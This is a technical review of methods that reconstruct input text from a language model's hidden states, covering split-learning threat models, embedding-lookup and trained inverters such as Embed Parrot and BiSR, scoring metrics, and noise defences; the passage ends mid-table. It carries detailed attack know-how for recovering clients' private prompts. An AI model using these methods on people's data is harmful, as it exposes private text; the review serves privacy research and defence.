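# Decoders that turn a language model's hidden states back into text: architectures and training objectives

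## Hidden states, inverters and the choices in building one

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes one vector per token. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. An inverter is a second model, or a search procedure, that takes hidden states and outputs the text that produced them. The model that computed the states is called the target model. Some published inverters recover about half the tokens of a short passage and others recover nearly all of them, but their designs differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what causes the gap.

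Much of this work comes from privacy research, where split learning is a common setting. In split learning, as described in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a client without the computing resources to train a large model alone keeps the first layers on its own machine. It runs its private text through them and sends the resulting hidden states to a server that holds the computationally heavy middle layers. In the simplest version, the client also sends the training labels. A language model's labels are the input text shifted by one token, so the server can read the text without inverting the hidden states. A three-part split avoids this by leaving the last layers and the labels with the client. In the LLaMA2-chat-7B example from *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024),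 the server holds the middle 28 of the model's 32 layers and the client holds two at each end. The server still receives hidden states, so the scheme's privacy depends on how hard they are to invert.

Outside safety auditors, as well as servers, may see hidden states. According to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025), auditors may receive them because they help to flag factual errors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

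Interpretability researchers build inverters to study the target model. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out how much of a passage a single vector retains. A privacy researcher would treat a token that the inverter misses as a failed attack, but in this work it may reveal something about the target model or a weakness of the inverter, and the two are difficult to tell apart.

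### From tokens to hidden states

Meta's Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector in the embedding layer, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,000 tokens. At this stage, a token has the same vector wherever it appears.

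Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. If h stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h′ for those that leave it, a simplified version of the equations in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reads:

u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each adds its output to the incoming vector rather than replacing it, so part of the original embedding can persist through many layers. The vector's width stays the same throughout, so a 10-token prompt gives a 10 by 4,096 matrix after the embedding layer and another of the same shape after each of the 32 layers.

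Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 amount to about 170 bits of information, which the matrix's 40,960 numbers can easily hold. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that the states in principle determine the prompt, so the practical difficulty is recovering it.

### What causal attention leaves in each state

The attention step for position i is a weighted sum. For one attention head (a layer runs several side by side), and leaving out a final linear map, the formula in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) comes down to this:

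aᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Each v is a transformed copy of one position's vector, and the weights α sum to 1. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the final position gives the words "refund", "order" and "please" weights of about 31%, 44% and 25%, so the output vector is a blend of all three transformed vectors.

The attention is causal because the sum stops at position i, so state i depends only on tokens 1 to i. If the seventh token of a 10-token prompt changes, rows 1 to 6 of every matrix stay the same, while rows 7 to 10 can all change.

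In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) measured these traces in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes, each a single matrix that turns a hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, to predict the token at the same position, at the next one, or up to three places back. The probes could recover earlier tokens from states at later positions, but less accurately in deeper layers. At the last token of a name or of a word that spans several tokens, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. For example, the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" soon loses much of the information about both "Star" and "Wars".

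An inverter that reads the states in both directions has more information to use than one that reads left to right. To recover token 4, for example, it can use state 4 and whatever states 5 to 10 still carry about that token. Chen and colleagues trained an inverter of each kind on the sixth-layer states of LLaMA2-chat-7B, and the one that read both ways scored no higher. Both were gated recurrent units, small networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. An analysis of the left-to-right network showed that it relied mainly on the current token's own state and a few just before it. Each state this early in the model probably identifies its own token well enough that its neighbours add little. The comparison covers only one layer and one dataset, so it leaves open whether the states of later tokens help more in deeper layers, where a token's own state carries less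 information about it.

### Three inputs that share a name

Papers on inversion use "representation" or "embedding" for three different inputs, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which one the inverter received.

The richest input is one hidden state per token, which is the full 10 by 4,096 matrix in the example above. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses this input, as do Dong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Its size grows with the text, so a 1,000-token prompt yields 1,000 vectors, each corresponding to one token to recover.

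Zhao and colleagues use only the last token's state. Causal attention gives that state access to the whole prompt, so it can carry information about every token, but it has 4,096 numbers however long the prompt is. That comes to 256 numbers per token for a 16-token passage and 16 per token for a 256-token passage. Training also rewards the target model for storing the passage in that state only insofar as this helps predict what comes next. Zhao and colleagues found that token recovery fell as passages grew longer, though the general meaning was better preserved.

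A sentence embedding is also a single vector, typically from a model trained to give related sentences similar vectors. Some of these models use the last token's state as the embedding, and others average the states of all tokens. The embedding can therefore be computed the same way as in the last-token case, but the model is trained differently. Dong and colleagues argue that this difference makes methods for inverting sentence embeddings a poor guide to inverting hidden states, which serve the model's next computation and correspond less directly to the sentence's meaning.

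Suppose one inverter recovers half of a 16-token passage from one vector, and another recovers 95% of it from 16 vectors. The first may well be better designed, but comparing the two architectures requires giving both the same input.

### Early work on sentence embeddings

The older literature deals mostly with sentence embeddings. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) already dealt with several design questions that come up in later inverters. They took the embeddings of 100,000 sentences from a collection of books and tried to recover the set of words in each sentence, ignoring word order. They trained two kinds of inverter on 200,000 other sentences from the same collection. One predicted separately, for each word in the vocabulary, whether it appeared in the sentence. The other was a small recurrent network that produced words one at a time, each conditioned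 on the embedding and the words already produced.

With embeddings from ALBERT, a compact language model, predicting each word separately found only 49% of the words in the sentence, but about 96% of the words it predicted were right. The recurrent network found 72%, and 77% of its words were right. It also balanced the two measures better on the other three embedding models. Song and Raghunathan present this as a comparison of two training losses, but the network changed along with the loss, so either could explain the gain. The same problem affects most comparisons between inverters.

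When they trained on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead of the 200,000 from books, the recurrent network lost only about two points on ALBERT, while the separate predictions lost seven on one of the other models. They left recovering whole sentences in order as an open problem and suggested language modelling as a promising approach.

### The choices in building an inverter

The hidden states have to be fed into the decoder, the part of the inverter that produces text. A small network trained from scratch can take vectors of width 4,096 directly. A pretrained language model needs an adapter, a small trained network that converts the states into vectors the model can use, because the model's own token embeddings may have a different width and in any case mean different things. Dong and colleagues feed the adapter's output to the encoder of an encoder-decoder model, the type used for translation,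 and the decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention layers. Zhao and colleagues feed the adapter's output to an ordinary decoder-only language model in place of token embeddings. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) argues that encoder-decoder models suit tasks whose output depends heavily on the input, while decoder-only models have the advantage of more extensive pretraining on text.

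Next comes the choice between per-position and whole-sequence decoding. A per-position decoder turns a 10 by 4,096 matrix into a 10 by 128,000 table of scores and picks a token from each row. It may read neighbouring states as it does so, but it never receives its own earlier output. Nothing can shift out of place, and a mistake at position 3 does no harm at position 4. A whole-sequence decoder writes the text token by token, and the probability of the text is a product:

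p(text | states) = p(t₁ | states) × p(t₂ | states, t₁) × p(t₃ | states, t₁, t₂) × …

Whole-sequence decoding lets the decoder use what it has learned about language where the states are unclear. But the decoder can also produce text that is fluent and wrong, or drop a token and misalign everything after it. The choice between decoding each position separately and decoding the whole sequence depends partly on the input. If the input is only the last token's state, there are no separate positions to decode, so whole-sequence decoding is the natural choice.

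Most inverters train on cross-entropy, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the true token. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training lowers the average over all positions. A whole-sequence decoder also conditions on preceding tokens, and in teacher forcing these are the true tokens from the training text. For the text "the invoice is overdue", the decoder learns to predict "overdue" after "the invoice is", even if by itself it would have written "the voice is". This makes training fast and stable, but when the decoder later generates text by itself, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which it was not trained to do. The true preceding tokens also make the next one much easier to predict, so a low training loss may partly reflect ordinary language modelling rather than good use of the hidden states.

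Some designs use other objectives. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) fit a linear map that brings each hidden state as close as possible to its token's embedding. Other designs reward the inverter when its text reproduces the observed state.

A trained inverter's probabilities can be turned into text by greedy decoding or beam search. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the best-scoring ones. Suppose a decoder gives "Send" a probability of 0.55 as the first word and "Sent" 0.45. The most probable next word is "the" in both cases, at 0.40 after "Send" and 0.90 after "Sent". Greedy decoding produces "Send the", with a joint probability of 0.22. A beam of width two keeps both first words and produces "Sent the", at about 0.41. For a per-position decoder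 the two methods give the same answer, because the scores at each position don't depend on the tokens chosen at the others. Beam search is useful there only with an outside score that links the positions. Politis and Pappas get this score from the target model itself, by running each partial text through a copy of the client's layers and keeping the two whose hidden states best match the observed ones.

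The last choice is the training pairs, which are texts together with the hidden states that the target model produces for them. The pairs need no human labelling, so anyone who can run the target model, or a copy of its early layers, can make as many as their computing power allows. Chen and colleagues make theirs with the publicly released weights even though the client has since fine-tuned its own copy, on the assumption that fine-tuning changes the hidden states little. Politis and Pappas fit their linear map on about 1,000 tokens (32 documents of 32 tokens each), while Zhao and colleagues train their adapter on about 10 million (640,000 passages of 16 tokens each). How closely the training texts resemble the texts to be inverted can also matter, as Song and Raghunathan's Wikipedia test showed.

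### Scoring a reconstruction

Five scores recur in this literature. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the reconstruction has the right token. Token F1 ignores position and takes the harmonic mean of the share of output tokens that occur in the original and the share of original tokens that occur in the output. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. BLEU measures how many of the output's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the original, and penalizes output that is too short. Exact match is the share of texts reconstructed with every token right.

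They can differ sharply on the same output. The table gives scores for two flawed reconstructions of "the nurse called the doctor", counting each word as one token.

| Score | "the doctor called the nurse" | "nurse called the doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 60% | 0% |
| Token F1 | 100% | 89% |
| ROUGE-L | 60% | 89% |
| BLEU | 0% | 78% |
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |

Swapping two words can reverse a sentence's meaning and still leave token F1 perfect. Dropping the first word may barely change the meaning, but it can reduce token accuracy to zero because every later word is one place off. Whole-sequence decoders can make this kind of error and per-position decoders can't, so token accuracy can make per-position decoders look better by comparison. The names of the metrics don't reliably show whether word order counts. Słowikowski and Majewski's token accuracy counts correct positions,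 whereas Chen and colleagues' token recovery rate ignores order.

Exact match also depends heavily on length. An attack by Politis and Pappas recovers 94.2% of tokens but reproduces only 13.7% of 32-token documents without an error. That is close to the roughly 15% expected if token errors were independent (0.942^32). At the same token accuracy, the expected share for 10-token documents would be about 55%.

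## Mapping each hidden state back to a token embedding

An inverter can score every token in the vocabulary and pick the highest, or it can predict an embedding and look up the token whose embedding is nearest. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng et al., 2024) introduced Embed Parrot, an early inverter for chat models. It predicts embeddings from the hidden states of Llama2-7B and ChatGLM-6B, using one state per token. Inverters that predict tokens directly, or that check their guesses against the observed states, have since surpassed it. Embedding prediction is now used mainly to shortlist candidate tokens for such a check.

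### Two baselines without training

Wan and colleagues started with two methods that need only the target model's own weights. One passes a state from an intermediate layer straight to the model's output layer, which normally turns the last layer's states into a score for each vocabulary token, and takes the top-scoring token. The other compares the state h with each row e of the embedding table and picks the token with the highest cosine similarity:

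cos(h, e) = (h · e) / (|h| |e|)

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths.

This lookup can work without training because part of the original embedding can persist through the layers. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) counts the lookup among the most widely used attacks on split inference and adds that token embeddings in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal. If the layers add a vector twice as long as the original embedding and unrelated to any token, the state's cosine similarity to its own token is still about 0.45, while its similarity to most other tokens stays near zero.

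The table gives F1 scores for both baselines at several depths. Wan and colleagues use the word-level F1 score of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark.

| Layer | Llama2-7B, output layer | Llama2-7B, embedding lookup | ChatGLM-6B, output layer | ChatGLM-6B, embedding lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 85.1 | 70.8 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 96.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 93.9 |
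| 15 | 3.3 | 61.7 | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| 20 | 13.1 | 53.5 | 65.4 | 60.7 |
| 25 | 18.1 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| 30 | 20.4 | 26.1 | – | – |
| Last | 23.0 | 16.7 | 39.2 | 40.2 |

The lookup gets worse with depth in both models. The output layer's score on Llama2-7B rises with depth, but this probably has little to do with recovering the input, because a language model's output layer learns to predict the next token. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) passed the hidden states of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 to its output layer. The top-scoring token was the current one less than 1% of the time at every depth they tested. It was the next token 24% of the time after 25 of the 32 layers, and 44% after the last. Wan and colleagues scored their results with F1, which ignores word order, so a correct prediction of the next word counts as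 recovered input.

On ChatGLM-6B, the output layer does well from the start, probably because that model, unlike Llama 2, uses the same vectors in its output layer and its embedding table.

These scores are rough, so a gap of a few points between two methods means little. At layer 0 of ChatGLM-6B, for example, the output-layer method gets 71% on F1 but 100% on ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap.

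### The trained version

Much of the information that the untrained lookup misses is still in the hidden state. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. The untrained lookup worked well up to layer 4, then steadily lost accuracy. When they trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, the lookup identified 93% of tokens from the last layer. Their task was much easier than Wan and colleagues', because the lookup chose only among the tokens of the same sentence, 58 on average, rather than Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. BERT's input embeddings also encode each token's position, which helped the lookup.

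Earlier text generation models also predicted embeddings. The models in *Von Mises-Fisher Loss for Training Sequence to Sequence Models with Continuous Outputs* (2018) output a vector at each step, and the word with the nearest embedding becomes the next word.

Embed Parrot puts a large pretrained network where Brunner and colleagues had a single matrix. For a 10-token text and Llama2-7B, it works as follows:

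1. The input adapter, a linear layer, converts the 10 by 4,096 matrix of hidden states to 10 by 1,600, the width of GPT-2 XL.
2. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, processes the ten vectors in place of token embeddings.
3. The output adapter, another linear layer, converts the result back to 10 by 4,096.
4. One of the two baseline methods, such as the cosine lookup, turns each of the ten rows into a token.

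Embed Parrot uses GPT-2 XL, a text generator, to decode each position, producing all ten output rows in one pass. Training raises the cosine similarity between each row and the input embedding of the true token. Because GPT-2's attention is causal, each row depends only on the hidden states at its own position and earlier ones.

Wan and colleagues also tried encoder-only and encoder-decoder models of similar size as the middle network, and report that the decoder-only model generally did best. They give no scores for the alternatives, so this is weak evidence about which architecture works best for inversion. The evidence also applies only to networks trained to output embeddings.

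They used a financial sentiment dataset of 76,800 lines and held out a fifth for testing. They trained one inverter for layer 30 of Llama2-7B and another for layer 28 of ChatGLM-6B, its last layer. They chose these deep layers because the baselines perform poorly there, and left shallower layers for later work. So it is unclear whether a trained inverter would beat the plain lookup in the early layers of ChatGLM-6B, where the lookup already scores above 90%.

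The paper's main results come from a different financial dataset of questions and answers. On Llama2-7B, the paper reports an F1 of 20.41 with the output layer, 26.08 with the lookup and 65.99 with Embed Parrot. On ChatGLM-6B, the three figures are 39.19, 40.23 and 75.08. However, a second table lists 65.99 and 75.08 as ROUGE-1 and gives Embed Parrot's F1 as 62.48 and 69.62. A breakdown by text length matches the second table, so the lower figures are probably correct, but the improvement over both baselines is large either way.

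The inverter's performance on unfamiliar text is harder to judge because very short passages raise its average score. The Llama2-7B version averages 63.55 on Wikipedia text, slightly more than on financial text, but it scores 98.58 on passages shorter than eight tokens and between 43 and 48 on every group of longer passages. Wan and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had memorised the short passages. A simpler explanation is that the raw Wikipedia files contain many blank lines, which are trivial to recover. On passages of 8 to 512 tokens, the inverter scores 8 to 20 points lower on Wikipedia than on financial sentiment text of similar length.

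Wan and colleagues also tried to make the output more fluent by adding the perplexity of the reconstructed text to the loss. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and they computed it with ChatGLM-6B or Llama2-7B. The added term lowered F1 on the question-and-answer data by about one point, from 62.48 to 61.61 or 61.42 depending on the model, and mostly didn't help elsewhere. It raised a semantic similarity score on Wikipedia passages of more than 512 tokens, but there were only a few of these. Wan and colleagues attribute the weak results to most of the texts being short. Another possible cause is that picking the nearest token is a discrete step that passes no gradient back. If they computed perplexity on the text after this lookup, the added term could not have guided the training.

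### Why predicting an embedding fails under uncertainty

A more basic weakness lies in the main loss. Suppose a hidden state fits "friend" and "boyfriend" equally well, and that in a toy space of two dimensions their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1. If the inverter outputs a vector u, also of length 1, its expected cosine similarity to the true embedding is:

½ u · (1, 0) + ½ u · (0.8, 0.6) = u · (0.9, 0.3)

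This is largest when u points along (0.9, 0.3), the average of the two embeddings. The inverter therefore minimizes its training loss by outputting a vector that points between the two embeddings, with a similarity of about 0.95 to each. If a third token's embedding is (0.95, 0.31), its similarity to the output is above 0.999, so the lookup returns that token even though the hidden state contained no evidence for it.

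A classifier over the vocabulary, trained with cross-entropy, reaches its lowest loss by giving "friend" and "boyfriend" a probability of 0.5 each and the third token zero. Whichever of the two it picks, it is right half the time, while the embedding lookup is always wrong.

The lookup can return the third token even when the two words are not equally likely. In the same example, it returns "friend" when the probability of "boyfriend" is below about 25%, and the third token when that probability is between 25% and 74%. Over that range, a classifier that chose the likelier word would be right 50% to 75% of the time.

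A loss based on squared distance has the same problem, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is also the average. *StateBridge* (2026) proves a related result, that ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) makes each fitted vector a weighted sum of the token embeddings used as targets.

Averaging does more harm when other embeddings lie between the candidates. If two equally likely tokens have embeddings at right angles and no others lie between them, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each and close to zero to everything else, so the lookup picks one of the two and does as well as a classifier. In crowded parts of the embedding table, a third token may be closer to the average than either candidate. Słowikowski and Majewski, who optimise an input vector for each position and then look up the nearest tokens, found that their errors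 on GPT-2 concentrate in such regions, mostly on common function words. The problem is probably worse in deep layers, because the states there leave more candidates open.

Published results fit this argument but don't prove it. Luo and colleagues trained a six-layer network to classify each hidden state by its token. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, it recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer they tested, including the last, in four models. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, recovered 63.25% of tokens from the sixth layer of GPT-2 with a ridge regression onto embeddings and a nearest-token lookup, and 91.67% with a recurrent classifier. But those two experiments also used different networks and training texts, and none of these comparisons changes only the objective.

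### What replaced it, and where it is still useful

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) tests a defence against three attacks that it describes as state of the art, none of which trains a map from hidden states to token embeddings. One classifies each hidden state, one searches for an input that reproduces the observed states, and one generates the text with a decoder.

Dong and colleagues had already used both search and generation on larger models than GPT-2. Their search recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 86.88, and their encoder-decoder inverter reached 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The search still ends with a cosine lookup in the embedding table, but averaging is less of a problem than in regression. The search looks for one input that reproduces the state, while a regression averages over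 all the tokens that might have produced it. On GPT-2 Small, the method in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* avoids averaging altogether by testing actual tokens until one reproduces the state.

Regression is still a sensible choice when training pairs are scarce. Politis and Pappas's linear map was trained on about 1,000 tokens, which can cover at most 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. A classifier trained on so little text has no examples of the rest, so it can't learn when to choose them. A map onto embeddings can still predict those tokens because the embedding table already contains their vectors.

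Luo and colleagues' classifier had this limit. After training on Wikipedia text, it recovered 98% of tokens from a deep layer of GPT-2 on similar text but only 61% on questions from SQuAD, where about a quarter of the tokens had never appeared in training. It also did poorly when trained on fewer than ten examples per vocabulary token. They largely solved the problem by placing each missing token at the end of 256 random sequences and running these through the target model. For Phi-3.5, this raised the number of tokens to run from 2.4 million to 73 million. An attacker who can make that many queries has little reason to choose regression over a classifier.

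Regression is also useful for proposing candidates that a later step checks. In the "friend" example, the lookup ranks the wrong token first, but its top three include both plausible words, and recomputing the hidden state for each could show which is right. Politis and Pappas's 94.2% attack uses ridge regression in this way to propose 32 tokens per position.

Słowikowski and Majewski's errors were also mostly near misses. With 2,000 optimisation steps per token, checking up to 10,000 candidates instead of 2,000 raised exact match on 10-token texts from about 84% to 97.5%.

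In deep layers, a short list of candidate tokens may not include the right one. Luo and colleagues tested a related lookup on a 36-layer GPT-2, comparing each hidden state with one stored example per vocabulary token. At layer 2, the right token came first 77% of the time and was among the top ten 90% of the time. At layer 30, those figures fell to 11% and 21%.

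## Classifying the token at every position with a small network

The averaging problem disappears if the inverter scores every token in the vocabulary instead of predicting an embedding. Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction (BiSR), an attack that Chen and colleagues presented in October 2024, does this with a recurrent network less than a hundredth of the size of the GPT-2 XL model inside Embed Parrot. The network guesses the text from the hidden states, and a second stage refines the guess by optimisation.

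Researchers still use the first stage, although newer attacks exist. Politis and Pappas ported it to GPT-2 in 2026, and their port is the recurrent classifier that scored 91.67%, compared with 63.25% for ridge regression. The port and the original code chose the same token in all 3,072 test predictions, so the port is faithful to the published design.

### How the inverter works

The attacker is the server in a three-part split. It doesn't have the client's fine-tuned layers, but it does have the pretrained versions from which the client started, which is what "semi-white-box" means. In the main experiments the client holds the first six layers of LLaMA2-chat-7B. The attacker takes the pretrained copy of those layers, freezes it and runs public text through it. For a 10-token text, training works as follows:

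1. The frozen layers turn the ten tokens into a 10 by 4,096 matrix of hidden states.
2. A one-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 256 units reads the rows from left to right and outputs a 10 by 256 matrix.
3. An output layer turns this into a 10 by 32,000 table, with one score for each token in LLaMA2's vocabulary.
4. The loss is the cross-entropy between each row of scores and the token at that same position.

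Training updates only the GRU and the output layer. Chen and colleagues describe the setup as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, with the frozen layers as the encoder and the GRU as the decoder. During the attack, the decoder receives the states that the client's real layers send to the server.

The GRU keeps a memory m of 256 numbers and updates it at each position. If hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, and bias terms are left out, the standard equations are:

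z = σ(W₁hᵢ + U₁mᵢ₋₁)

r = σ(W₂hᵢ + U₂mᵢ₋₁)

n = tanh(W₃hᵢ + r ⊙ U₃mᵢ₋₁)

mᵢ = (1 − z) ⊙ n + z ⊙ mᵢ₋₁

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The old memory carries over where z is near 1, and the new content n replaces it where z is near 0. The network computes n mostly from the current hidden state. The output layer uses mᵢ to score the token at position i.

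The three W matrices are 256 by 4,096 and the three U matrices are 256 by 256, for about 3.3 million parameters. If the output layer is a plain linear map from 256 units to 32,000 tokens, it adds 8.2 million, for a total of about 11.6 million. A single linear map from the hidden state to the vocabulary would need 131 million. The GRU is smaller because it reduces the hidden state to 256 units before the output layer.

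Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Mirage*, kept the frozen-layer recipe but used a much larger network, with 4,096 GRU units and about 232 million parameters for Llama-2-7B. They were testing a defence against the refined attack, so their scores don't show whether the larger network makes better first guesses.

### What per-position decoding gains and loses

BiSR's inverter treats the probability of a text as a product with one factor per position:

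p(text | states) = p(t₁ | h₁) × p(t₂ | h₁, h₂) × p(t₃ | h₁, h₂, h₃) × …

The GRU's memory carries information from earlier states, not from earlier guesses, so errors don't spread.

This also makes training match the attack, since the inverter receives only hidden states in both. It therefore needs no teacher forcing, unlike the whole-sequence inverter for split models in *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs*. It also doesn't have to learn when to stop, because it outputs exactly one token per hidden state.

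The drawback is that no language model checks whether the tokens make sense together. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an inverter trained on news articles reconstructs a coding prompt about HTML with "CBS" in place of "CSS". A language model would assign "CSS class" a much higher probability than "CBS class" there. The GRU could in principle learn which words tend to go together, but only from its training text, and news articles rarely mention style sheets.

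Separate decisions can also conflict. Suppose the first state makes "New" slightly more likely than "Los", and the second makes "Angeles" more likely than "York". A left-to-right inverter outputs "New Angeles" because it scores the first position before the second state arrives. A whole-sequence decoder with beam search could keep "Los" as an alternative and output "Los Angeles". Reading the states in both directions could also help here, though it did not improve results on sixth-layer states.

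### How much the choice of network matters

Chen and colleagues trained five networks on the same news text and tested them on the sixth-layer states of LLaMA2-chat-7B, using texts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The table gives all three of their scores as percentages. METEOR compares words and gives credit for synonyms, and token recovery ignores word order.

| Network | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Token recovery |
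|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.15 ± 0.93 | 86.88 ± 0.27 | 77.69 ± 0.72 |
| Self-attention, one layer | 76.32 ± 1.53 | 85.46 ± 1.41 | 76.83 ± 1.62 |
| LSTM | 80.72 ± 0.64 | 86.76 ± 0.20 | 80.92 ± 0.65 |
| GRU, both directions | 82.91 ± 0.72 | 88.03 ± 0.18 | 83.21 ± 0.55 |
| GRU, left to right | 83.54 ± 1.16 | 88.58 ± 0.69 | 83.92 ± 0.78 |

The left-to-right GRU did best, but it scored only about seven points higher than the worst network. The LSTM, an older recurrent design that works in much the same way as a GRU, scored almost three points lower than the GRU. That suggests part of the spread comes from training details rather than from what each type of network can do. The samples are also small, at about 30 texts per run in the standard set-up, where the attack runs on five batches of two texts every 200 training steps, up to step 600.

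The linear map, which reads one state at a time, scored about the same as the self-attention layer, which can draw on any position that its attention covers. So most of what the inverter needs must be in the token's own state. This agrees with the earlier finding that the GRU relies mainly on the current state and a few before it. That finding comes from a PIQA example, for which Chen and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each hidden state contributed to each output token. When they did the same for LLaMA2's own next-token predictions, computed from the same states, the contributions came from a much wider span of text.

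The six-point gap between the linear map and the GRU may come from the GRU's nonlinearity rather than its use of context. Luo and colleagues' classifier is also nonlinear, and on text like its training data it did very well even in the last layer without seeing any neighbouring states.

A further experiment helps explain why 256 units are enough. Chen and colleagues trained a pair of matrices to compress each hidden state to fewer values and expand it back to 4,096, then ran the inverter on the result. The inverter scored about 40 on ROUGE-L with 32 values per token and over 60 with 128, compared with about 83 on the full states. They trained the matrices to preserve the whole state, not the token's identity in particular, so a compression designed for inversion might need fewer values.

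### Where the hidden states in the training pairs come from

BiSR trains its inverter on hidden states from the pretrained layers, then applies it to states from the client's fine-tuned layers. To measure how much the pretrained weights help, Chen and colleagues compared the inverter with an autoencoder baseline whose encoder has the same structure as the client's layers but lacks their pretrained weights. When recovering news articles on LLaMA2, the inverter reached a ROUGE-L of 95.66 and the baseline 49.99.

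The gap varies a lot between target models. The table gives averages over the five datasets in the paper's main comparison. These averages are more reliable than the scores for individual datasets, because an appendix table lists nearly the same LLaMA2 scores under different dataset headings.

| Target model | BiSR's inverter | Baseline without pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 85.0 | 46.5 |
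| ChatGLM3-6B | 81.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT2-large | 86.9 | 76.2 |

The baseline's scores are surprisingly high. A decoder trained on the states of an unrelated network should recover almost nothing from the target model's states. The baseline's encoder probably shared something with the target model, perhaps the embedding table, since part of each token's embedding persists through the early layers. If so, the comparison understates the value of the pretrained weights, and the gap on GPT2-large may be small only because six layers change the embeddings less in that model.

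Fine-tuning, by contrast, made little difference. Chen and colleagues had the client train its own layers on code for up to 24,000 steps before the attack began, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The overall size of those matrices grew by two thirds, but the inverter's ROUGE-L on PIQA was 80.50 without this training and 82.63 after 24,000 steps. The inverter scored 82.27 on Vicuna-7B, a separate chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA2. Chen and colleagues call this the "not-too-far" property and suggest that it may be specific to language models. In a similar test on an image model, reconstructions got steadily worse as fine-tuning went on.

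Inverters trained on the states after layer 5, 10 or 15 of LLaMA2 also worked on other layers, best on nearby ones, and those trained on deeper layers transferred better. When the training and test layers match, the inverter does worse as the layers get deeper, though on LLaMA2 and ChatGLM3 its score stays above 90 in the shallow layers. BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, leaked less than the text generators.

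Noise is a bigger obstacle. In one defence, the client adds noise to each token's embedding and then substitutes the nearest real token, so the client's layers process altered text. To recover the original text, an inverter has to learn which tokens tend to replace which, or infer each replaced token from the surrounding ones. The ordinary GRU, trained on clean text, scored 74.73 under the weakest noise and 28.34 under the strongest.

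Chen and colleagues responded by adding noise to the training pairs. They trained four GRUs, one without noise and three at different noise levels, then froze them and trained a small gating network to weight their outputs. This combination scored 80.96 under the weakest noise and 52.31 under the strongest, which was enough to ruin the client's own fine-tuning. Some of the gain could come from using four GRUs instead of one, which makes the model larger. But in a separate test on GPT2-large, single inverters also improved when trained with noise, and did better the closer the training noise was to the real noise.

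Adding noise directly to the hidden states was a stronger defence. As the noise increased, the ordinary GRU's score fell from 31.58 to 7.64, and the score of a combination of noise-trained GRUs fell from 55.13 to 26.67. To reach these scores, the attacker had to read the states after layer 9 instead of layer 6, because the layers in between remove some of the noise.

### What text to train on

The choice of training text matters more than the choice of network. The next table gives ROUGE-L scores for LLaMA2 when Chen and colleagues trained the inverter on one kind of text and attacked another. Each row is a kind of text to recover, and each column is a kind of training text. "Maths" is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and "Questions" is PIQA. The last row covers only names, dates and other sensitive entities in news articles.

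| Text to recover | Code | Maths | Questions | Wikipedia | News | News, entities replaced | News, entities masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 95.78 | 59.25 | 61.13 | 55.18 | 67.54 | 65.02 | 67.11 |
| Maths | 70.71 | 93.85 | 74.53 | 91.41 | 88.05 | 85.27 | 83.73 |
| Questions | 66.92 | 79.13 | 94.97 | 61.91 | 83.87 | 82.91 | 83.80 |
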